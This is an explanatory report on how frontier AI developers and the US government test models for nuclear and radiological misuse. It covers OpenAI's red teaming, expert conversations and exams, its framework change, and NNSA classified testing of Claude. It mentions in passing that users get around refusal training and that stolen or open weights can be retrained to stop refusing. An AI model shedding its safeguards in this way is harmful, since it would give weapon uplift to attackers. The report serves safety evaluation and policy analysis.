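# How Frontier AI Developers Guard Against Nuclear and Radiological Misuse

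## What nuclear and radiological misuse involves, and why companies struggle to test for it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for a few dangers serious enough to affect whether and how they release them. Several involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Nuclear misuse means using a model to help make or acquire a nuclear explosive, steal nuclear material or sabotage a nuclear facility. Radiological misuse means using a model to help spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, as with a "dirty bomb". *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) and similar work examine a separate question, whether AI should have a role in commanding and controlling a country's own nuclear forces.

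Developers mostly try to measure uplift, the added ability a person gains from a model over what they could do with other available resources. A model that repeats an encyclopaedia article on fission gives no uplift, because the reader could have opened the encyclopaedia. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, applies the idea to people with little training and considers how much better they can plan a mass-casualty attack with the model than with a search engine. The large developers have also published safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards follow, and many of these frameworks depend on some judgement about uplift.

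### Four threats

A government that wants nuclear weapons is the most capable potential misuser, and the least like the lone attacker that most AI safety tests are designed around. It can build reactors and enrichment plants and employ thousands of scientists for decades. A chatbot might save it time on a hard engineering problem, though it does not need one to explain fission. Under Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, US officials who decide what nuclear information to classify must consider whether the information would significantly help potential adversaries develop or improve a nuclear weapon capability and, separately, whether it would help terrorists.

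In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Lackner and Kara (2025) judge that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state actor, such as a terrorist group. They allow that such a group might build a crude device, possibly with information that is already public. It would still need the nuclear material, which is much harder to get than the information.

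Radiological devices are easier to make than nuclear weapons. They spread radioactive material, or expose people to it, without a nuclear explosion, so an attacker doesn't need to understand the physics of a bomb. The usual fear is that an attack would contaminate a city district and cause evacuation, a long clean-up and public panic, more than that it would kill people on the scale of a nuclear blast. Plausible attackers include small groups and individuals. Anders Breivik, who killed dozens of people in Norway in 2011, gave roughly 30 pages of a 1,500-page manifesto to radiological and nuclear terrorism, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026).

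An attacker can cause harm by sabotaging a nuclear facility, without building a bomb or stealing any material. A successful attack on a nuclear power plant could release a massive amount of radiation beyond its perimeter, and Lackner and Kara point to the 1986 Chernobyl accident as a guide to the possible outcome. The attacker could be anyone from a state at war to a single employee. In 2014 an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 reactor in Belgium. Investigators never identified the culprit, but they learned that two employees with access to vital plant systems had earlier left the country to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. NTI, the nonprofit that recounts the case, also lists attempted drone attacks on nuclear facilities in Ukraine, France and the Middle East, and a 2019 cyberattack on India's Kudankulam plant.

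### Why material has been the main barrier

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, meaning certain forms of uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Less than one per cent of mined uranium is the fissile kind, uranium-235, and plutonium comes from reactors. Producing either in weapons-usable form requires industrial facilities that take states years to build and that other states watch for. A group without state backing would therefore have to steal the material or buy stolen material.

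Knowledge has long been a weaker barrier than access to nuclear material. In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. *AI "Born Secret"?*, an essay by Zhang and Henderson on how US nuclear secrecy law might apply to AI, quotes his conclusion that if an average student could do this, governments needed stronger safeguards on plutonium. A paper design is far from a working device, so the episode doesn't show that building one is easy. But most nuclear security experts now agree with Phillips that the material is the main thing to control.

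An annex to the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on the subject, classifies the material that matters most as Category I. This category covers 2 kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233, and 5 kilograms or more of unirradiated uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. (Unirradiated means, roughly, that the material has not spent time in a working reactor.) These thresholds determine how heavily a state must guard a store, and are not estimates of what a weapon requires. Lackner and Kara describe Category I as the material that could lead most directly to an improvised nuclear weapon.

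Another way to defend the material is to have less of it, which limits what a thief could take even with an AI model's help. More than 20 countries have pledged to keep highly enriched uranium out of new civilian facilities and to convert or close existing reactors that run on it as soon as feasible. Two of them, Nigeria and Poland, have since eliminated their stocks.

Radioactive sources are a different problem because they are harder to do without. Hospitals treat cancer with them, and factories use them to sterilise medical supplies. They are kept in far more places than Category I material, many of them ordinary workplaces, and a source that is useless for a nuclear explosion can still contaminate a building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, therefore publishes separate security guidance for them. *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Radioactive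 Material and Associated Facilities* covers theft for the purpose of exposing people or dispersing the material, while another document covers theft for a nuclear explosive and sabotage of nuclear facilities. A further IAEA guide, *Security of Radioactive Material in Use and Storage and of Associated Facilities*, covers the places that hold the sources.

If material is easier to reach, planning and technical skill make up more of the obstacles an attacker faces, and a language model might supply them. The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues gives some support to this. They had non-experts draft attack plans in all four CBRN domains and found material uplift only in the radiological one. The uplift appeared in a pre-release model, which Amazon then retrained and retested until it fell below the study's thresholds. Experts scored the plans on paper and nobody carried one out, so the result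 is evidence about the quality of planning and only indirect evidence about real attacks.

### How operators protect nuclear facilities

The international benchmark for protecting nuclear material and facilities is an IAEA document of 2011 with the unlovely name INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The agency is now revising it for the first time in more than a decade. Two ideas run through this kind of guidance, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) sets out both for an AI audience. (The Forum is the industry body of leading AI developers for work on frontier safety.)

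Defence in depth puts several independent layers of protection, physical and digital, between an attacker and any one target, so getting past one layer does little to help an attacker past the next. The graded approach matches protection to consequences, so weapons-usable material gets the strictest security and targets whose loss would do less harm get less. The Category I threshold is a numerical application of the graded approach.

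If someone attacks anyway, the defence relies on detection, delay and response. Cameras and network monitoring raise the alarm. Barriers, restricted areas and the isolation of critical control systems from outside networks slow the attacker down, which gives guards or police time to arrive. These measures depend on each other, since a barrier only helps if someone has called for a response. *Security of Radioactive Sources* (2025), a guide from the irradiation industry's association (iia) and the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), applies the same functions to commercial irradiation plants and adds deterrence as the first step.

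Insiders are a known weak point in all of this. According to NTI, they were involved in almost all nuclear thefts and acts of sabotage whose circumstances are known. Insiders hold valid passes, know the systems, and have colleagues who trust them. After Doel-4, Belgium expanded surveillance and extended its rules against employees working alone in sensitive areas.

Operators also restrict information about facility layouts, transport schedules and security systems, so that an attacker has trouble choosing a target. This is the part of the defence most exposed to an AI system that can read and combine many public documents. The Forum discussed this concern in detail in its workshops with nuclear security experts.

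### Restricted Data

American nuclear weapons information is secret by default, whereas most official secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category called Restricted Data, which the Code of Federal Regulations defines by subject: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. Anything in those fields is Restricted Data unless the government has removed it from the category. New information that fits the definition counts as classified until the Department of Energy's classification director rules on it. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine.

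The category is narrower in practice than the definition suggests. The classification director starts from a list of presumptions. Detailed designs of nuclear explosives and the critical steps in producing nuclear material are presumed secret. Basic physics, the general effects of nuclear weapons and most civilian reactor technology are presumed open, though uranium enrichment is not. If significant doubt remains about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

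How this applies to a private AI company is less clear. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the Department of Energy to classify information that a private party generated without any government contract, but only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can do so, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. The phrase "born secret" tends to obscure this formal step. Zhang and Henderson still think the Act could apply to AI quite directly. A model that gave out bomb-making instructions might be communicating Restricted Data even if it had assembled them from public sources, and if users could extract such information from a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), the weights themselves might be born secret.

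Their main precedent dates from 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, who had worked from interviews and public material. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it set out certain concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a federal judge blocked publication. The ruling carries limited weight because it was only a preliminary injunction, the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, and the decision does not bind other courts. But the same reasoning remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, which allows reviewers to classify a document because of how it combines facts that are each unclassified, or because a large collection of such facts is sensitive as a whole. People often use language models to combine scattered public facts.

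### Who can write the test, and who can mark it

To test whether its model can give real help with weapon design, a company needs questions whose answers would matter to a weapons builder, and writing them requires knowing which parts of the work are difficult. Someone must also judge whether the model's answers are right. A confident, fluent answer that is wrong may be harmless, or may even set a weapons programme back, but a company without the reference answer cannot tell it from a dangerous one.

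Searching the internet won't reliably show a company whether a model's answer is secret or correct. An unauthorised disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so a published claim may still be secret, and it may also be false. The company cannot simply ask a retired weapons designer either. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the technical accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is Restricted Data, because their comments would show an adversary which version to believe. The rule does not mention AI models, but a model's answers come largely from the open literature, and a cleared expert who marked them right or wrong for a company without clearance would reveal much the same information.

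Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that evaluating nuclear risks is challenging for a private company acting alone. The Forum adds that without realistic information on threats and vulnerabilities, a developer has trouble working out how harm might occur, designing a test for it, or deciding what result should count as alarming. Lackner and Kara suspect that this perceived difficulty helps explain why AI developers have discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones.

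Biological misuse is easier to test for. US classification rules presume biology and medicine to be open subjects, and much of the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is in journals and textbooks. A company can hire virologists to write hard questions and mark the answers without asking anyone's permission. Several groups have run controlled trials of biological uplift, comparing volunteers who had a model with volunteers who had only the internet. No comparable trial on nuclear weapon design appears in the public record. Gupta and colleagues included a nuclear arm in their study, but limited it to acquiring nuclear material and moving it across a border. Its technical reviewers could qualify through decades of work at reactors, which involves different expertise from weapon design.

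Nuclear misuse is harder for a company to test for than biological misuse, but preventing it depends less on getting the test right. In biology, as the Forum notes, a developer can identify particular knowledge that is harmful in itself. In the nuclear case, an attacker who has learned everything still lacks the material, which is guarded regardless of what a model has told anyone.

Developers have two ways around the secrecy. One is to test for risks in the steps before weapon design. The experts in the Forum's workshops recommended focusing on the theft of material and the security of facilities, which companies and specialists can talk about without discussing how a device works. This is sensible for terrorism but does little to address state programmes, since a state can make its own material instead of stealing it.

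The other way is to work with a government that already holds the secrets. In the United States that is mainly the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. In October 2024 the presidential *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* directed the department to develop rapid tests of AI models for nuclear and radiological risk, including tests that draw on Restricted Data. A company that takes this route gets better-informed testers but can't see all of the testing. Zhang and Henderson worry that a few big laboratories can rely on private conversations with officials to arrange it, while smaller developers have no clear procedure to follow. They want the government to publish thresholds and guidance.

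### The safeguards a developer can add

Developers test a model to learn how much protection it needs. They then protect it in layers, starting with the training data. A developer can filter out documents with sensitive nuclear content so that the model never learns it, although the Forum considers how well this works an open research question. The next layer is refusal training, which rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. Few developers rely on refusal training alone, because determined users keep finding ways around it.

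Developers can use classifiers, separate AI systems that label conversations as concerning or benign, to decide when to block an answer or call in a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the trade-off in setting them. An overcautious system refuses legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, while an overly permissive one may help someone dangerous. Account monitoring covers many conversations by the same user, which matters when questions that seem innocent individually are concerning together. It also lets a company ban the user or alert the authorities.

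Under vetted access, the developer checks who a customer is and gives a reactor engineer or a national laboratory fuller answers than it gives an anonymous member of the public.

Most of the other layers depend on keeping the model weights secure. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's classifiers or account checks, and can train it to stop refusing requests. No theft is needed for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Lackner and Kara conclude from this that those who guard nuclear facilities will have to plan for attackers whose models have no working safeguards.

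## OpenAI's unclassified nuclear and radiological tests

OpenAI has tested several of its models for nuclear and radiological misuse using only unclassified information. Its results are a good guide to how well a company can test for these risks without a government's help. In 2025 OpenAI decided that testing without that help was inadequate, and it removed nuclear and radiological risk from the list of dangers it must measure before each major release.

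### Red teaming GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked red teamers, who deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, to test whether GPT-4 could help someone develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was that the model could quickly gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to a non-expert.

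GPT-4 was most likely to benefit individuals and non-state groups without formal scientific training. It could outline how past proliferators had succeeded and criticise a user's own plan for acquiring what they needed. It was much weaker on detail. Its answers were often too vague to use, and some contained errors that could have delayed or sabotaged an attacker's project. Longer answers tended to be less accurate, and answers to requests for multi-step instructions for a radiological device were especially likely to be vague or wrong. The wrong answers often looked persuasive, which reduces the benefit for untrained users because they are the least able to spot a mistake.

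It is hard to measure nuclear risk from this exercise because OpenAI described the findings for all four kinds of weapon together and gave no scores, and the red teamers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for such a purpose. OpenAI also pointed out that, besides information, an attacker needs equipment and materials that export controls and licensing make difficult to buy. But the comparison with search engines was a direct, if informal, attempt to measure uplift. The nuclear tests that OpenAI published in early 2025 contain no such comparison.

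### The tests of early 2025

By then OpenAI was testing under a formal policy, its Preparedness Framework, which then scored each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, including CBRN. According to *Deep research*, the system card for a web-browsing model of that name, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. A bad enough nuclear result could therefore stop a release in principle, but OpenAI concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, which it considered to have the lowest barriers to entry, and gave the nuclear and radiological tests no separate score.

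OpenAI published the *o3-mini System Card* in January 2025 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). The card describes three tests. In the first, ten nuclear and radiological experts held 123 conversations with an unreleased version of o3-mini that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Scale, a data company, found the experts, who trained on the framework's risk levels and took a 20-question quiz on them. The experts looked for places where the model could help create a weapon and rated each conversation.

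The experts rated 61 conversations low, 54 medium and 8 high. Other experts then reviewed the eight high ratings and lowered all of them to medium or low. When OpenAI gave the same prompts to the version of o3-mini with safety training, every response was rated low, and most were refusals.

In more than two-fifths of the conversations, a specialist thought the unguarded model posed a medium risk. It isn't clear how worrying that is, because OpenAI did not define a medium nuclear risk in detail. In biology, it gave a medium score to a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, and regarded the danger as limited because such experts already know a good deal. OpenAI also did not explain why the reviewers overruled their colleagues on the eight high ratings. Without classified reference answers, two specialists who disagreed about an answer on weapon design would have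 had no sure way to settle it.

The other two tests were multiple-choice exams with questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. One has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on subjects relevant to nonproliferation, such as reactor physics, enrichment and the theft of nuclear material. The other has 87 harder questions that require calculation, connections between fields, and tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and seldom write down. Most topics in the harder exam concern radioactive sources or sabotage, and only enrichment and improvised nuclear devices relate directly to nuclear explosives, which is roughly the balance one would expect from an author working without classified information.

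o3-mini did about as well as o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on the 222-question exam and about 10 per cent worse on the 87-question one. Safety training made little difference to o3-mini's score on the 222-question exam, so the model's general nuclear knowledge remained available, whatever effect the training had on how it handled requests for weapons help.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, repeats both exams but includes no expert conversations. GPT-4.5 roughly matched o3-mini on the 222 questions. It beat GPT-4o, an older model, by nine percentage points on the 87 harder questions. Deep research scored highest on both exams, with 77 per cent on the larger and 74 per cent on the harder.

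OpenAI concluded from the unclassified information available that none of the three models could meaningfully assist in developing radiological or nuclear weapons. Each time, it cautioned that it had used no US classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the US Department of Energy.

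For deep research and GPT-4.5, OpenAI added the familiar argument that fissile material and the plants that enrich or reprocess it are hard to obtain and conceal. It also offered this as context for radiological risk, but the argument is much weaker there because a dirty bomb needs no fissile material.

### What the exam scores can show

A multiple-choice exam is cheap to run, needs no expert to mark it, and makes models easy to compare. It can also help rule out a danger, since a model that fails basic questions about enrichment is unlikely to be much use to someone trying to enrich uranium. A high score is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 policy document, says of the company's tests in general that some can help show that a model has not reached a dangerous level, but that passing them does not establish that it has. By early 2025 the best nuclear scores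 were well above the range that could rule out danger in this way.

OpenAI does not describe an expert baseline for either nuclear exam, so the deep research score of 74 per cent might be better or worse than that of a working nuclear engineer. OpenAI did have expert baselines for its multiple-choice biology exam on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. The most common expert answers on that exam were right 80 per cent of the time, and an individual with a relevant PhD needed 63 per cent to reach the 80th percentile.

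Even with an expert baseline, the exams would not measure uplift, because they test the model alone. OpenAI calls GPT-4.5's nine-point gain over GPT-4o an "uplift", but this is a difference between two models, with no user involved. The informal race against search engines in 2023 and one of the biology tests of o3-mini came closer to measuring uplift. In the biology test, seven experts spent a week answering long questions with the model's help, and all seven found it significantly useful beyond what the internet gave them.

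Picking the right answer from a list is also easier than producing it. OpenAI addressed this in biology by removing the options from 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, which it said made the test harder and more realistic. GPT-4.5 scored 18 per cent on this version, against a median of 42 per cent for scientists with PhDs, but 56 per cent on a multiple-choice virology exam, above the human average. The two tests cover different material, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the nuclear scores could overstate what a model would contribute to a real project.

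The harder nuclear exam is also small, with 87 questions, so each is worth more than a percentage point. GPT-4.5 leads GPT-4o by about eight questions. If one treats the questions as a random sample of everything Hecla might have asked, a score of 74 per cent has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, though comparing two models on the same questions is more reliable than either score alone. OpenAI's error bars leave out this sampling uncertainty. They reflect how much a model's answers vary between attempts at a fixed set of questions, and OpenAI acknowledges that the method can understate uncertainty for very small sets.

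These are mostly reasons to think the scores exaggerate the danger. But OpenAI treats all such results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, further training or additional tools could bring out more.

Deep research's ability to browse the web also makes its scores harder to interpret. When a test is meant to measure reasoning, OpenAI counts looking up the answer as contamination and tries to prevent it. But an attacker would not care whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or found it in an old conference paper, and the GPT-4 red teamers had identified this kind of searching as the main risk. A score earned partly by browsing may therefore be quite relevant to the misuse of public information. It still provides little evidence about the secret parts of weapon design, because Hecla's questions are unclassified.

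### From tracked category to research category

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the policy behind these tests. Version 2 of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has three "tracked categories", for which OpenAI tests its models and prepares safeguards: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into a new group of "research categories". To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria:

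1. There is a plausible route by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
2. OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe, which means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. The risk is "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
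5. People would feel the harm immediately, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI did not say which criterion nuclear risk fails, but its explanation points mainly to the second. Although basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, the expertise needed to make a working weapon is substantial and classified, so the subject "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". OpenAI also cited the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment, which bears more on whether AI opens a plausible route to harm. Severity is very unlikely to be the failed criterion, because OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and prioritises them in its research for that reason.

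The explanation fits radiological misuse less well. Much less of that subject is secret, and the Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues found some radiological uplift without using classified data. A dirty bomb might well not cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a reason not to track the risk, but OpenAI did not make that argument. It said only that its work on nuclear risks informs its efforts on the "related but distinct" risks of radiological weapons.

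The change removed most of the firm obligations, as the table shows.

| | Tracked category | Research category |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Automated tests before every covered release, and deeper studies where needed | No fixed schedule; OpenAI works on threat models and better tests |
| Capability thresholds | High and Critical levels, set in advance | None for nuclear or radiological risk |
| Release | A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards first | No set condition; OpenAI may heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |
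| Development | At the Critical level, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards | No set condition for nuclear or radiological risk |
| Publication | Test results for each category with major releases | Summaries of findings "where feasible" |

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews test results for tracked categories before a release and recommends what to do. For research categories, it receives periodic reviews and considers whether the evidence justifies a change in policy. OpenAI still committed to work on nuclear and radiological risk by continuing to build safeguards against high-risk questions about making weapons, measuring how well its models refuse them, and consulting US national security officials about how to assess the risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the new version, listed nuclear and radiological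 capabilities among the current areas of focus for threat models and advanced tests.

There is a reasonable case for the change, because a threshold is only as reliable as the test used to measure it. OpenAI had acknowledged three times in early 2025 that its nuclear tests could not cover some important steps. If it had kept the category, it would have continued to publish reassuring results that it did not fully trust. The new arrangement at least makes clear that the work is unfinished.

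A company's obligations become lighter when it can't measure a danger, even if the danger hasn't changed. OpenAI does not always handle uncertainty this way. In its 2026 governance framework, it reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. For nuclear weapons, the same caution would have been a reason to keep the category and assume the worst about the steps OpenAI could not test. The difficulty of getting fissile material partly justifies treating nuclear weapons differently, but it does not justify doing the same for radiological misuse.

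OpenAI also does not have to do all the measuring itself, because the second criterion allows it to adopt tests that others have built. The NNSA has already run classified tests on Anthropic's models. If OpenAI had comparable results, its stated reason for not tracking nuclear weapons would be much weaker.

### OpenAI's policy and testing in 2026

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework stayed in force as "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks.

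On paper, the new document covers nuclear and radiological risk again. OpenAI lists CBRN as one of four systemic risks, along with cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and promises to estimate how likely and how severe CBRN harms would be. It also sets a far lower threshold for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A dirty bomb that forced the evacuation and clean-up of a city district could plausibly cause that much damage.

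OpenAI sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers. The lowest covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information, or minor help to experts. The definitions of the upper two mention only biological and chemical threats, so OpenAI doesn't describe what a model would have to do to reach them on nuclear or radiological grounds. Instead, it gives almost the same explanation it gave in 2025, and says it will continue to develop threat models and talk to national security officials.

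OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, covers a much more capable model. OpenAI assessed the model under the same three tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework as in 2025. The assessment includes four biological tests for the High threshold and four for the Critical one, but no nuclear or radiological test. Several of the biological tests use unpublished laboratory data. Later that month OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and classified them under the same three categories.

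The categories also determine some of a model's safeguards. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that it had dedicated monitoring for CBRN misuse of GPT-4.5 and had filtered the training data to remove a narrow set of CBRN proliferation material with little or no legitimate use. For Astra, OpenAI describes a more elaborate system, in which a fast classifier scans each conversation for sensitive topics and a second AI model examines whatever is flagged and can block the response. But the first classifier looks only for biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. A conversation about radioactive sources would not trigger it, so any protection would have to come from another safeguard, such as the model's training to refuse.

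Sabotage is a partial exception, because some of it involves hacking. OpenAI judged Astra to be its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person guiding each step. Its cyber safeguards are meant to prevent, among other disasters, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure. That would include a cyberattack on a nuclear power plant, but not physical sabotage by an insider.

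## The US government's classified testing of Claude and other models

Anthropic had been working with the Department of Energy for about a year when OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation would require collaboration with the department. Staff from the NNSA and the department's national laboratories tested Claude on a Top Secret computer system, where they could use the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Neither side published the results. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration put the arrangement in doubt.

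### How the NNSA came to test Claude

The NNSA began by testing Claude 3 Sonnet, the mid-sized model of the three in the Claude 3 family, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Anthropic disclosed the work to Axios that November, and the resulting article, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, is the main public account. The pilot was due to run through February 2025, which gave the NNSA time to also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model that Anthropic had launched in June 2024.

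NNSA experts red-teamed Claude to find out whether it would share dangerous nuclear information and whether people could misuse it, for example to develop weapons. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the government needed to test whether AI could generate outputs that might pose "nuclear or radiological risks". Anthropic later added another purpose, to learn whether language models could also help address nuclear security risks.

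Anthropic has given two start dates. In a February 2025 post about its work with the national laboratories, it said that in April 2024 it became the first frontier developer to take part in a Top Secret evaluation of this kind. Axios also dates the red teaming from April. But in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dates its formal partnership with the NNSA from February 2024. Most likely, the two sides agreed to work together in February and started testing in April, since it would take some time to settle terms and install a commercial model on a classified system. Axios also mentions February 2025, which was the planned end of the pilot.

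Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Amazon runs separate cloud facilities for Top Secret work that are cut off from the public internet. The testers could not have used the ordinary Claude service, because a classified question would have sent a government secret to a private company's servers. Even a question that contains no secret can be sensitive, since what a weapons designer chooses to ask reveals which steps are difficult. And under the "born secret" doctrine, an answer might count as Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. With a copy of the model inside a classified system, the testers could ask any question and keep the transcripts there.

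Customers were already using Claude 3 Sonnet when the pilot began, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been on sale for months when Axios reported the plan to test it. The NNSA's findings could therefore improve the safeguards on those models and their successors, but could not have delayed or prevented either release. Claude 3 Sonnet was also less capable than the larger Claude 3 Opus, so a reassuring result would not have applied to the best Claude model then available.

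Anthropic did not disclose the findings, citing their sensitivity, but told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public doesn't know what the testers asked, what result would have alarmed them, or whether Claude ever gave an answer that the NNSA considered dangerous. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because an adversary who knew which questions Claude answered correctly would know which of its answers to trust. Secrecy about how many people took part and how many hours they spent is harder to defend, because it seems an adversary would gain little from knowing either.

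### What cleared testers can find out

Cleared experts working inside a classified system can authoritatively judge whether an answer about weapon design is correct, which nobody in OpenAI's unclassified tests could do. NNSA staff have the classified reference answers those tests lacked and can discuss them with each other.

Cleared testers can also recognise when a model has reached a secret by combining public facts. A company can't detect this by itself, since it doesn't know what the secret is. The government raised the same concern about combining public facts in the *Progressive* case.

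The government may also know where real weapons programmes get stuck. A model with a mediocre score on a general nuclear exam could still be dangerous if it solved the particular problem holding up one country's programme, while a model that knows a lot of reactor physics might be harmless. OpenAI's exams count every question equally and were written without classified information about which ones matter. Classified tests are therefore the most promising way to study how much models could help state programmes.

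Even with access to classified information, red teaming does not measure uplift. Experts know which questions to ask and notice wrong answers, so they may get help from a model that a novice would never get. Their questions may also contain part of the answer. Measuring uplift would also require a comparison group without the model, and no public account of the pilot mentions one.

Secrecy also limits what the developer learns. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic said that the NNSA shared only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. An engineer who hears that a model is too helpful on some topic, but can't read the conversation in question, has to guess which answers are unacceptable. The two organisations later built a classifier for nuclear conversations, partly to put the government's knowledge into a form Anthropic could use.

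Outsiders have to trust both the government's testers and Anthropic, because they cannot check whether the testers pushed Claude hard enough or whether Anthropic fixed what they found. The Department of Energy was also becoming a user of the product its staff were testing. In February 2025, when the pilot was due to end, scientists from several of its laboratories tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own research problems at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam. Later that year, Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with the department under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science, and noted that Claude was already in use at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. There is no sign that any of this made the nuclear tests less rigorous, and the NNSA has strong reasons of its own to take leaks of weapons information seriously, but nobody independent can confirm that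 the tests were unaffected.

Anthropic went on selling both models after the pilot, which suggests that the NNSA found nothing alarming enough to make the company withdraw them. This is weak evidence, because the pilot was voluntary and the NNSA might have responded to worrying results by asking for better safeguards instead. On the other hand, the two organisations' decision to build a classifier suggests that both thought some nuclear conversations needed more protection than Claude's training provided.

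### The wider federal arrangements

The pilot involved one company and one agency. In the second half of 2024, the Biden administration built a broader system for testing AI models, and the Department of Energy was responsible for the nuclear work in each part.

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with the Department of Commerce, which officials finished signing in August 2024, divides the testing between the two departments. Energy would lead classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological threats, before and after a model's release. Commerce would lead unclassified tests for most other dangers and negotiate with AI companies for both departments' access to their models. Commerce staff could learn the classified nuclear results only if they had security clearances and a need to know. The memorandum provides no money, and either department can leave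 with 30 days' notice.

The Commerce Department did its part of this work through the US AI Safety Institute, a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and left out other frontier developers.

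President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25, 2024) then gave the Department of Energy a standing duty to test models. It is more specific about testing models for nuclear risks than any other public document. The department, acting mainly through the NNSA, had until February 2025 to seek the capability for rapid, systematic tests. This capability was to include facilities for classified and unclassified work, regularly updated automated tests, an interface for human red teamers, and the legal and technical means to move a company's model into those facilities quickly and securely.

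The department was also to be able, by late April 2025, to complete an initial nuclear and radiological evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model. That is fast enough to be useful before a release, unlike the tests of Claude 3 Sonnet. The NNSA was to test each model in the form it received and, where appropriate, after further training or other changes that might bring out more ability. Testing these modified versions would help show what someone could do with a stolen copy.

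From July 2025, the department had to send the president a report at least once a year. In each report, it had to summarise every evaluation, state whether anything needed correcting, including to prevent the disclosure of Restricted Data, and judge whether its test methods were adequate. The reports are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the department met its deadlines or what it concluded. The deadlines all fell after Donald Trump returned to office. He revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day, 20 January 2025, but left NSM-25 in force for another sixteen months.

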